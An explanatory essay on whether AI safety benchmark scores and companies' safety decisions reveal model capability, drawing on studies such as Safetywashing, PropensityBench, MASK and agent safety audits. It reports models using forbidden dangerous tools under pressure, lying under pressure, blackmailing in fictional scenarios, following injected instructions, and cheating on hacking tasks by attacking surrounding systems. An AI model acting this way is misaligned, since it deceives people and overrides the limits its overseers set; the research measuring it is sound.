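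## Do safety scores of existing AI systems reveal their capability?

The leaks calculated so far depend on invented figures for how often working and failing designs are safe, because nobody can measure those rates for agents that don't exist. But researchers have tested dozens of finished language models for both safety and capability. If the two kinds of score are correlated, anyone who sees a model's safety score can make a fair guess at its capability.

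*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first large comparison of this kind. It measures the *capability correlation*, the rank correlation across models between a safety score and a measure of general capability.

### How to compute a capability correlation

Ren and colleagues began with 26 chat models, ranging from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion. They collected each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), which covered areas such as school mathematics, medical exams and common sense. They put the scores in a table called the benchmark matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1 so that each test counts equally.

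The next step combines the 12 scores into one. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and its value for a model is that model's capability score. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table. With 12 unrelated tests and many models, it would have accounted for about 8%. So a model that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the others.

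The last step compares two rankings of the models, one by capability score and one by safety score. Ren and colleagues reversed some safety scores so that higher always meant safer. With n models, and d for the difference between a model's two ranks, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)),

if there are no ties. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them are one place out, so the squares add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1.

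These are some of the results for the chat models:

| Safety benchmark | A high score means that the model | Capability correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people would like | 0.79 |
| Jailbreaks, computer-generated text (GCG) | resists the attack | −0.28 |
| Jailbreaks, written by people | resists the attack | −0.31 |
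| Jailbreaks, refined by another model (TAP) | resists the attack | −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | lacks dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. One of them, ETHICS, correlated with the capability score almost as strongly as MMLU, a broad knowledge exam that was one of the score's 12 inputs. MMLU's correlation with the score was 0.83, while that of MATH, another input, was only 0.62.

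Ren and colleagues worried about what they call safetywashing, in which companies pass off capability gains as safety progress. A company that trains a larger model will probably see its ETHICS score rise, and can then claim the model is more ethical. It can't do this with a test whose scores correlate negatively with capability, because a larger model tends to score worse. Ren and colleagues therefore describe the tests of hazardous knowledge as not prone to safetywashing.

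Those tests reveal more about capability than any others in the table. A rival who knows the direction of the correlation can learn as much from −0.88 as from 0.88. The hazardous biology score correlated even more strongly, at −0.91, with the computing power used in training, which companies often keep secret.

### From correlation to bits

Suppose that safety and capability scores jointly follow a bell curve. Learning a model's safety score narrows the range of capability scores it could plausibly have. The width of that range, measured by the standard deviation, shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ²). Each halving of the width is worth one bit, so the score reveals

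−½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits.

The formula squares the correlation, so its sign makes no difference. The ETHICS score cuts the width to 57% of what it was, revealing 0.81 bits. The hazardous biology score cuts it to 48%, revealing 1.05 bits. The sycophancy score reveals 0.43 bits, and the three jailbreak tests reveal between 0.06 and 0.15 bits each.

A score can reveal more than 1 bit here because capability has many possible values, whereas in the earlier examples the only question was whether a design works. For a closer comparison, suppose a reader wants to know whether a model is in the more capable half, and learns only whether it is in the safer half. On the same bell-curve assumption, learning that a model is in the safer half on ETHICS raises the chance that it is in the more capable half from 50% to 81%, a leak of 0.29 bits. Learning that it is in the safer half on hazardous biology lowers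 that chance from 50% to 16%, a leak of 0.36 bits.

These figures are rough. The formula is exact only for normally distributed variables, and it requires an ordinary correlation instead of a rank correlation. Converting the rank correlation to an ordinary one would add about 0.05 bits for ETHICS. The small number of models is a larger source of error. With 26 models, a measured correlation of −0.28 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.1, and the real uncertainty is larger because many of the models came from the same few families.

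A correlation of zero doesn't guarantee a leak of zero either. Suppose a third of models are weak, a third middling and a third strong, and only the middling ones take dangerous shortcuts, because the weak ones never notice them and the strong ones foresee the consequences. Safety then has no correlation with capability, but a bad safety score proves that a model is middling, and the scores leak 0.92 bits of information about capability.

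### What a model knows and what it tends to do

Ren and colleagues suggested one reason for the differences between tests. ETHICS tests knowledge, by checking whether a model can recognise right and wrong. Other tests measure *propensity*, meaning what a model tends to do when it has the choice, rather than what it can do. They warned against relying on this distinction without measuring, and their own results support this, since sycophancy is a propensity but got worse quite steadily as models became more capable.

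*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) draws the distinction more formally. More of a capability always helps with a task, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. In the paper's example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A model that is too cautious takes the $10, and a reckless one takes the chance of $500. The paper also points out that many propensity scores mix in capability, because the test situations vary in difficulty and a model may fail because a situation is too hard for it.

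In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure safety separately from capability. They gave an AI agent a task and two tools that could supposedly complete it. One tool was safe, and the other used a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a computer system. The instructions forbade the dangerous tool and explained the harm it would do. The safe tool always returned an error that the agent couldn't fix. Increasingly senior people then sent the agent up to 12 messages that added pressure, for example by shortening the deadline. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent ever used the forbidden tool.

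The dangerous tools were simulations, so an agent needed no skill at hacking or chemistry to choose one. The models also had similar knowledge of the rules. When asked, they said in more than 99% of cases that the forbidden tool was off limits. But OpenAI's o3 used it in 10.5% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79%, although both were among the leading models of 2025. Qwen 3 8B, a far smaller model, had a rate close to Gemini's, at 75.2%. A model's score could also change while its capability stayed the same. Giving the dangerous tools harmless-sounding names raised o4-mini's rate from 15.8% to 59.3%.

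Across the 12 models, the correlation between safety and general ability was only about 0.10. Under the formula, that corresponds to a leak of 0.007 bits, compared with about 1 bit for hazardous biology. The paper is inconsistent about whether the more capable models were slightly safer or slightly less safe, but the direction doesn't affect the size of the leak.

That is encouraging, but 12 models are too few to establish that the leak is so small. The true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.6, which would mean a leak of nearly 0.4 bits. A small sample proved misleading in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), where a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety scores across seven models vanished across 18.

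The measure of general ability was also imperfect. Sehwag and colleagues used ratings from LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had treated the same site's ratings as a measure of alignment with human preferences, and those ratings correlated at 0.62 with their capability score. A noisy measure of capability tends to make correlations look weaker than they are.

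### Do the correlations hold for newer models?

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. They dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings and compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

Capability benchmarks mostly agreed with each other, and two tests of different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, agreed about as well as two tests of the same ability. Safety benchmarks agreed much less. The average correlation between two tests of the same safety concept was 0.29 lower than between two tests of the same capability, and pairs of bias tests or refusal tests often had correlations near or below zero. A model therefore has no single safety score, and how much a score reveals depends on which test produced it.

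Scores for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour still correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlations with capability were strongly negative, which fits the earlier results for sycophancy and hazardous knowledge. Ignoring signs, however, the four groups' average correlation with capability benchmarks was only 0.04 higher than their average correlation with other kinds of safety benchmark. The difference was 0.06 among models released from October 2024 onward, so the pattern has not disappeared.

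The clearest case is the accuracy score on BBQ, a test for social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that this score correlates more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. OpenAI used BBQ as the only bias benchmark in its GPT-5 release, and Anthropic did the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A rival could therefore learn something about a model's reasoning from its bias score, but would have little need to because both companies also published MMLU scores.

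Knowledge can also make a model look less fair. In another test, a model guesses from someone's age, race, education and other details whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. A model that knows more about real inequality may give answers that differ more between groups, and so get a worse score.

Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from their format. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring method, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between two tests about twice as strongly as a shared concept. For example, a multiple-choice refusal test correlated at 0.50 with questions from the law school admission test. But two separate traits explained the models' answers to individual questions noticeably better than one did, so the tests probably don't measure the same skill.

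This may also explain some of Ren and colleagues' results. ETHICS, TruthfulQA and the hazardous biology test all use fixed answers, as many capability tests do, while the jailbreak tests use free text. But format can't explain everything, because MT-Bench also uses free text and still had a correlation of 0.79.

### When a score says little about the model

A safety score can also reflect something a company has added to the model. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sample of 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge, and it refused to answer 666. They counted refusals as wrong answers, so a model that knows the answers but won't give them looks the same as one that doesn't know them. A rival who took the score at face value would underestimate the model.

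Filters can hide even more about a model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect safety scores because filters blocked the dangerous prompts before they reached the models. Those scores don't show how either model would have responded.

A safety score, like a verdict, reveals less to a well-informed reader. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, general ability correlated with the success rate of attacks at −0.47, equivalent to about 0.18 bits of information. After the researchers subtracted the averages for each model and each language, the correlation was −0.03, or less than 0.001 bits. A reader who already knew how able each model was overall, and how well models usually did in each language, would have learned almost nothing more about ability from the attack results.

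### From finished models to unbuilt designs

None of these correlations measures what a verdict on an unbuilt design would leak, partly because every model in the samples had already trained successfully. The table of 1,000 designs includes 800 that never work, but developers rarely release their failures for others to test. The benchmark studies can therefore show only whether safer working models tend to be more capable, not whether safe designs are more likely to work at all.

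The finished models also vary far more in capability than the designs a serious developer would compare. Suppose the second developer can already narrow a design's likely capability to a range one third as wide as the spread among Ren and colleagues' models. If the ETHICS score stays just as noisy, its correlation with capability falls from 0.82 to 0.43, and the leak falls from 0.81 bits to 0.15 bits.

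The studies are more useful for showing which kinds of evidence behind a verdict would reveal capability. A predictor might judge a design partly by estimating how the finished agent would behave in tests like these. If it calls the design safe because the agent would lack dangerous knowledge, it is making an inability argument, and the verdict suggests a weak agent. If it relies on the agent's understanding of ethics, the verdict suggests a strong one. Evidence about what the agent would choose under pressure may reveal much less. PropensityBench comes close to giving a conditional verdict, because it gives the agent a simulated dangerous capability and measures whether the agent uses it. Its low correlation is some evidence that conditional verdicts would leak less than unconditional ones, as they did in the invented example of ambitious and restricted designs.

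A verdict that combines several kinds of evidence could reveal much less about a design's capability than the evidence itself. Suppose the predictor estimates a design's scores on ETHICS and on hazardous biology, and bases its verdict on their average. One score rises with capability and the other falls, so the effects nearly cancel. If the two scores are related only through capability, the average leaks about 0.004 bits. But if the predictor publishes both scores to explain its verdict, a reader can estimate the design's capability from each, and the leak rises to 1.3 bits.

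## Can a safety test be built so that capability drops out?

Averaging two scores can cancel out their links to capability, but only if the two are a suitable pair. Researchers have also tried more general methods, which include splitting a score into a part that depends on capability and a part that doesn't, comparing what a model says with what it believes instead of with the truth, and measuring capability separately and subtracting its effect.

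### Splitting the score

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. The same standard applies to a language model that answers questions and gives its confidence in each answer. Calibration matters even more for a predictor, whose answers are all probabilities.

The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between confidence and result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Let c be a level of confidence and a the share of answers at that level that are right. As Ren and colleagues point out, the score is then the sum of two terms, each averaged over all the answers:

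Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a).

The first term is the calibration error. The second is the refinement term, which is close to zero for a model that is nearly always right.

Suppose three models each state the same confidence on every question:

| Model | Confidence | Answers right | Calibration error | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, overconfident | 90% | 80% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
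| Weak, overconfident | 70% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Weak, well calibrated | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The first two models are equally overconfident, by ten percentage points, but the strong one has a much better Brier score because it gets more answers right. It even beats the third model, which is perfectly calibrated. A company could therefore improve its Brier score a lot by training a more capable model, but hardly at all by fixing overconfidence.

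Real models show the same effect. Across the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested, accuracy had a correlation of 0.955 with the Brier score but only 0.201 with the root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the first term. Under the bell-curve assumption, dropping the refinement term cuts the information leaked about accuracy from 1.75 bits to 0.03. The results were similar for image classifiers.

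A model can also have zero calibration error without being useful. In the table of 1,000 designs, 140 are unsafe, so a predictor that gave every design a 14% chance of being unsafe would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use it to choose between designs. The refinement term would expose this flaw because it also measures how well a model separates likely cases from unlikely ones. Removing the term therefore removes some information that matters for safety.

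The calibration error also has to be published alone, without figures such as the model's average confidence. A well-calibrated model with an average confidence of 90% gets about 90% of its answers right, so anyone who saw both figures could infer its accuracy.

One could keep the Brier score and ask researchers to use it only to compare versions of the same model, where it may isolate calibration well enough. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would keep following such a rule. Early researchers who tested image classifiers on corrupted pictures proposed measures that controlled for capability, but later work went back to measures that didn't. Ren and colleagues prefer tests with the control built in, as it is in the calibration error. Most safety scores, however, don't have a formula that separates so neatly into two parts.

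### Comparing a model with its own beliefs

A model that knows more will usually say more true things, even if it is no more honest. Several of the same researchers tried to separate honesty from knowledge in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs, true or false. They released the test in March 2025 with 1,000 public examples and kept another 500 private.

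*MASK*, a model ranking page from Scale Labs, which helped develop the test, uses the question of whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. The researchers first ask the model this question three times in a neutral setting. If the answers agree, they ask two related questions. If those answers are also consistent with the first, they treat the original answer as the model's belief. Otherwise, they count the model as having no belief on the subject.

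In a separate conversation, the model gets a *pressure prompt*, which gives it a reason to say something false, such as an instruction to act as a publicist whose employer would find the truth inconvenient. Another language model identifies the claim about the mammoths in each reply, and a program compares the claims. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie. If the model dodges the question or has no belief, the example counts as neither honest nor a lie. Accuracy is scored separately by comparing the belief with the truth, so a model that sincerely believed the zoo had mammoths could be scored as honest but inaccurate.

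The method seems to measure roughly what it is supposed to. Its automatic verdicts matched human labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, once it was no longer under pressure, whether its earlier statements had been true. Its answers agreed with the test in 83.6% of the cases the test had marked as honest or as lies.

Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated with accuracy at 0.873 and with honesty at −0.599. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, which suggests that a company can't raise its honesty score just by training a bigger model. But a correlation of −0.599 means the honesty score still carries about 0.32 bits of information about computing power, compared with 1.04 bits for accuracy. The honesty score therefore reveals less about capability than accuracy does, but doesn't hide it completely.

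Part of the reason is how the test treats ignorance. The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model doesn't lie, and a model with no belief can't lie. Scale Labs acknowledges that unclear beliefs raise the score. The effect can be large for a very weak model:

| Model | Beliefs that are accurate | Honest | Lies | Neither | Honesty score | Honest, leaving out "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
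| Llama 3.2 1B | 23% | 14% | 13% | 73% | 87% | 51% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82% | 48% | 27% | 26% | 73% | 64% |
| Grok 2 | 73% | 14% | 63% | 23% | 37% | 18% |

The tiny Llama model had the lowest rate of lying in the study and was also one of the two least accurate models. If we count only the examples in which a model was clearly honest or clearly lied, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied at a lower rate than the Llama model.

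Ren, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether ignorance explained the whole trend. After they removed the examples where a model had no belief, the correlation between honesty and computing power was weaker but still negative. It disappeared on a stricter measure, which counts a model as lying if it lies even once in ten attempts. According to a post introducing *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers were confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

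#### Newer models

By 2026, some of the most capable models were also among the most honest on MASK. Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 89.1%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview.

Other capable models did much worse. On Scale Labs' private examples, Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 95% when allowed to reason first, while an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56%. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a blog post previewing one researcher's project, reports a similar split among seven newer models. Accuracy still rose with computing power, and most of the models followed the old trend on honesty, but two were far more honest than that trend predicted and also ranked at or near the top on accuracy.

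This suggests that the score now depends heavily on what companies train their models to do. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest reduced its rate of lying. When Ren, Agarwal and colleagues just told a small Llama 2 model to be honest and truthful, its score rose by 12 percentage points, although the instruction can't have made it much more capable. A rival who sees a high honesty score may therefore learn more about the company's priorities than about how capable its model is.

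Companies don't agree on what should count as a lie, though. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses a modified version of MASK that ignores false statements when the model is obviously playing a role. On that version, Grok 4.5 was dishonest 0.67% of the time and Grok 4.6 1.90%. Anthropic used MASK scenarios to build a collection of lies for its own research, and it takes a stricter view. It considers something to have gone wrong if a model says one thing when asked neutrally, says the opposite under pressure and sticks to it when challenged, whether or not anyone calls that lying.

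### Subtracting capability afterwards

If a test can't exclude capability, researchers can measure capability separately and adjust for it. Wang and colleagues did this in July 2026 for four safety tests for AI agents. R-Judge has a model read records of what agents did and label which were unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo check whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it works with. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks with several steps.

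The audit covered up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. It measured capability by averaging each model's scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Wang and colleagues ranked the models on knowledge and on each safety test, then used a straight line to predict each model's safety rank from its knowledge rank. The difference between the actual and predicted ranks is called the *residual*.

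In the earlier example, five models have capability ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and safety ranks 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, where 5 is best. The best-fit line predicts a safety rank of 3.8 for the model ranked 4 on capability. Its actual safety rank is 5, which is 1.2 places safer than predicted. Across the five models, these differences, called residuals, have no correlation with capability.

Wang and colleagues compared two tests by correlating the tests' residuals. If two safety tests agree only because knowledge raises scores on both, this correlation should be close to zero.

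#### What the adjustment found

Before any adjustment, more knowledgeable models tended to do better on a set of retail customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44).

The second finding weakened when Wang and colleagues added newer models. Across 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, which would reduce the leak from about 0.16 bits to 0.02. But the 95% intervals are wide (−0.85 to +0.09 for the original 21 models and −0.54 to +0.22 for all 40), so these data aren't enough to tell whether the relationship changed or ever existed.

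Safety and knowledge can also be strongly correlated within a company even when the overall correlation is weak. Among eight OpenAI models, the more knowledgeable ones tended to be better at avoiding blackmail and leaks (a correlation of +0.59). Among four models from the French company Mistral, the safety ranking was the exact reverse of the knowledge ranking. With so few models, these patterns could easily be due to chance, which would produce a perfect reversal of four models one time in 24. If the patterns are real, a rival who knows which company made a model could learn a lot about how knowledgeable it is from its safety score, even if the score reveals almost nothing to anyone else.

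After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues found no clear relationship between customer-service success and the three safety tests that covered enough models. We would expect this result if the adjustment had removed capability. But with about 18 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. For AgentHarm, the interval ran from −0.79 to +0.23, so a strong relationship is still possible.

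The clearest result was that AgentHarm still correlated at +0.72 with a separate test of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. Knowledge, as measured by the two exams, can't explain that correlation. It isn't very surprising, though, because both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests.

Even this estimate has an interval from +0.17 to +0.97. It uses 19 models from only eight companies, and models from the same company often share data and safety training. Wang and colleagues therefore recalculated the correlation for random draws of companies instead of individual models. One draw might include OpenAI three times and leave out Mistral, which can change the result a lot. Two more models had no usable AgentHarm score. The estimate stayed positive for any scores they might have got, but the interval would have included zero if both had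 scored 0.90.

The audit gives some direct evidence that safety can vary while capability stays about the same. OpenAI's o3-mini, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had similar knowledge scores, but they avoided blackmail and leaks in 99%, 70% and 19% of decisions, respectively. Someone who saw only those percentages might wrongly conclude that the models differed greatly in capability.

### How scoring rules let capability back in

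AgentHarm measures what fraction of each harmful task an agent completes, and the agent's safety score is 1 minus the average fraction. An agent that tries to do harm and fails therefore counts as safe. Suppose two agents accept every harmful request, but one completes 80% of the work and the other, less capable agent completes only 20%. The first gets a safety score of 0.2 and the second gets 0.8.

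A model can score well on a safety test because it fails at the harmful task, just as an unconditional verdict can pass a design because it doesn't work. In the audit, the highest AgentHarm score among the 18 models that completed the three main tests went to Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest on GPQA. The score alone doesn't separate refusals from failed attempts. When Wang and colleagues used refusal rates instead, the adjusted correlation with the jailbreak test fell only from 0.72 to 0.67, so failed attempts probably don't account for most of the correlation.

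InjecAgent has a similar difficulty with invalid replies, which are ones that make no sense. Less knowledgeable models produced more of them, and Llama 3.1 8B gave only 116 valid replies out of 300. The model's safety score was 32% with invalid replies ignored, 12% with them counted as successful attacks, and 74% with them counted as safe.

The scoring formula matters for R-Judge too. Its main score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are right. Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would catch them all and be right 52.7% of the time, giving

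F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690.

Five of the 21 real models scored lower than this, even though all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

The same answers also give a second score, the share of harmless records that a model correctly calls harmless. This score correlated with MMLU at only 0.16, compared with 0.76 for F1. By the bell-curve formula, F1 leaks 0.62 bits about a model's knowledge and the second score leaks 0.02. But a program that always answered "safe" would get full marks on the second score, so it isn't simply better than F1.

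### Only the capability that was measured

MMLU and GPQA test knowledge, but not planning or tool use. Wang and colleagues tried adding a test of tool use, but found that it rewarded strict syntax. Their adjusted scores may therefore still reveal a lot about an agent's practical abilities, which are likely to interest a rival more than the agent's results on knowledge tests.

Adjusting a safety score for one ability can even make another easier to infer. Suppose that knowledge and planning are unrelated, and that the score correlates at 0.5 with each. Subtracting the effect of knowledge removes variation unrelated to planning, so the score's correlation with planning rises from 0.5 to 0.58. The information it leaks about planning rises from 0.21 bits to 0.29.

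### Could these methods work for unbuilt designs?

A conditional verdict already splits the score by leaving out the chance that the design works. The remaining part can still be correlated with that chance, just as the calibration error can be correlated with the part of the score it leaves out.

MASK needs a finished model to question, but the predictor could estimate how an unbuilt agent would do on such a test. A design that never learns anything would have no beliefs to contradict, so it would look perfectly honest. The predictor could refuse to score agents without stable beliefs, but a rival could then infer from a missing score that the design probably doesn't work, just as they could from the rejection of an improbable premise.

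Statistical adjustment would be harder still. Researchers can fit a line to data from 20 finished models because they can test each model's capability. For unbuilt designs, they would have to get capability estimates from the predictor, as they would for the lottery. The line might also be wrong for agents much more capable than any that researchers have tested.

Even a perfect adjustment would protect the secret only if nobody published the original score. In the five-model example, someone who knows the line and learns that a model has a safety rank of 5 and a residual of 1.2 can subtract the residual from the rank to get 3.8, which is the line's prediction for the model ranked fourth on capability.

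## What do public safety decisions reveal about a system?

Nobody can ask a superhuman predictor these questions yet, but AI companies already make public decisions about whether their models are safe. Many of those decisions depend on what the models can do, so a rival can often infer a model's capabilities from the decision.

### Safeguards tied to capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs such safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

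A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Anyone who knows this definition can infer something about a model's capabilities from its safeguard level.

OpenAI applied the definition to its Astra model in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. It tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new standards. On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. It published its *Safety overview* (2026) with the release two days later.

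A company reveals less by saying it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold than by saying the model "has reached" it. Suppose outsiders give a new model a 20% chance of being past the threshold. The company adds safeguards to every model that is past it, and to a quarter of the others because it can't be sure about them. An announcement of safeguards then raises the outsiders' estimate to 50%, and the company's decision reveals an average of 0.32 bits about whether the model is past the threshold. If the company could always tell, and added safeguards only where they were needed, its decision would reveal 0.72 bits.

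OpenAI's September post gave detailed test results as well as the level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent ones, during which the model also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Astra also needed far fewer tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could have announced the safeguards without these results, but readers would have had to take the level on trust.

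Even a test of propensity revealed something about Astra's capability. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Those rates reveal little about how capable Astra is, but OpenAI added that Astra had still solved some of the tasks without cheating.

It used to be just as easy to infer how capable a model was from Anthropic's safety decisions. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model was sufficiently far from every threshold. Rivals could therefore infer from each such release that the model was well short of them. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its reports now put more weight on the overall level of risk. The company must still address whether a model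 has crossed a threshold, but it may go into less detail if its safeguards are already strong enough for a model that has. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still pairs thresholds with safeguards.

The looser wording can reduce how much a safety decision reveals. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether Claude Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons, but it applied strong safeguards anyway. If a company applied strong safeguards to every model, rivals would learn nothing from them, but users of weak models would face needless refusals.

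Anthropic was more definite in judging that the model fell short of the novel weapons threshold, because of its limits in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and choosing hypotheses to pursue. A rival hoping to build an automated scientist could learn something from this inability argument.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic started using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review, the first it had held before widespread internal use of a model. On 7 April it announced that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it would give the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in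 usage credits.

Anthropic said it restricted the model because of a leap in its ability to find and exploit software flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed that the model's ability to exploit flaws was a primary motive. Anthropic also said that its scaling policy had not required the restriction, so outsiders couldn't infer the model's capability from a threshold in the policy. They could infer from the restriction alone only that Anthropic thought the model was dangerous enough to justify giving up some sales.

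The accompanying documents revealed far more. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had produced 181 working attacks on flaws in the Firefox browser, while the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. In another test, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs.

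They also wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for this, and that the skill had come from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This may have been the most useful part of the announcement for a rival, because it suggests a company can reach the same level without a special set of hacking examples. It also suggests that the model would be good at ordinary software work, which the published coding scores confirmed.

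Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of most of the flaws because software makers had patched fewer than 1% of them. For some, they published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the hash, so readers have to trust Anthropic until it releases the document. Anyone can then check the document against the hash, and a match will show that Anthropic had the finding in April.

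#### What Epoch AI found

Two months later, the research group Epoch AI checked the claim against public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The group combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them on exploiting flaws, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

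Epoch AI gives two reasons why some people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Both models also scored near the maximum on several of the older tests, which hid the gap between them.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were also spending much more on the search, helped by Anthropic's credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used several AI tools on it. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage probably came mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging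 which flaws mattered.

The public evidence supported half of Anthropic's claim well but left the other half open. It also gave rivals an estimate of the size of the lead, which the announcement had not included. If the trend had continued, a model as good at exploiting flaws would have arrived around November 2026.

#### Did competitors change course?

In September, OpenAI described similar plans for Astra, limiting the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers before widening access for defenders. But OpenAI attributed these precautions to its own test results and to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, and its posts don't mention Mythos. It had also released its first model with High cyber safeguards in February, two months before Anthropic's announcement, under an existing policy. The Mythos restriction may have influenced OpenAI's plans, but these documents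 don't show that it did.

Anthropic changed its approach in June when, by its own account, it released one new model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that blocked high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to a few trusted partners. Rivals could then measure the model's capability themselves by using the general version for ordinary tasks, so they had less need to infer it from Anthropic's safety decisions.

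### Are danger warnings advertising?

The best-known earlier case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI released only a small version at first, citing possible misuse such as fake news, then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. By then, two computer science graduates had published their own replica. *Claude Mythos*, a post by the blogger thezvi, calls Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 that a company initially withheld from the public entirely, though the public did get the small version of GPT-2. The post adds that OpenAI held GPT-2 back as a general precaution because it didn't know what effects the model would have, while Anthropic could point to specific attacks. Rivals learn less about what a model can do when a company withholds it out of uncertainty than when the company cites specific attacks.

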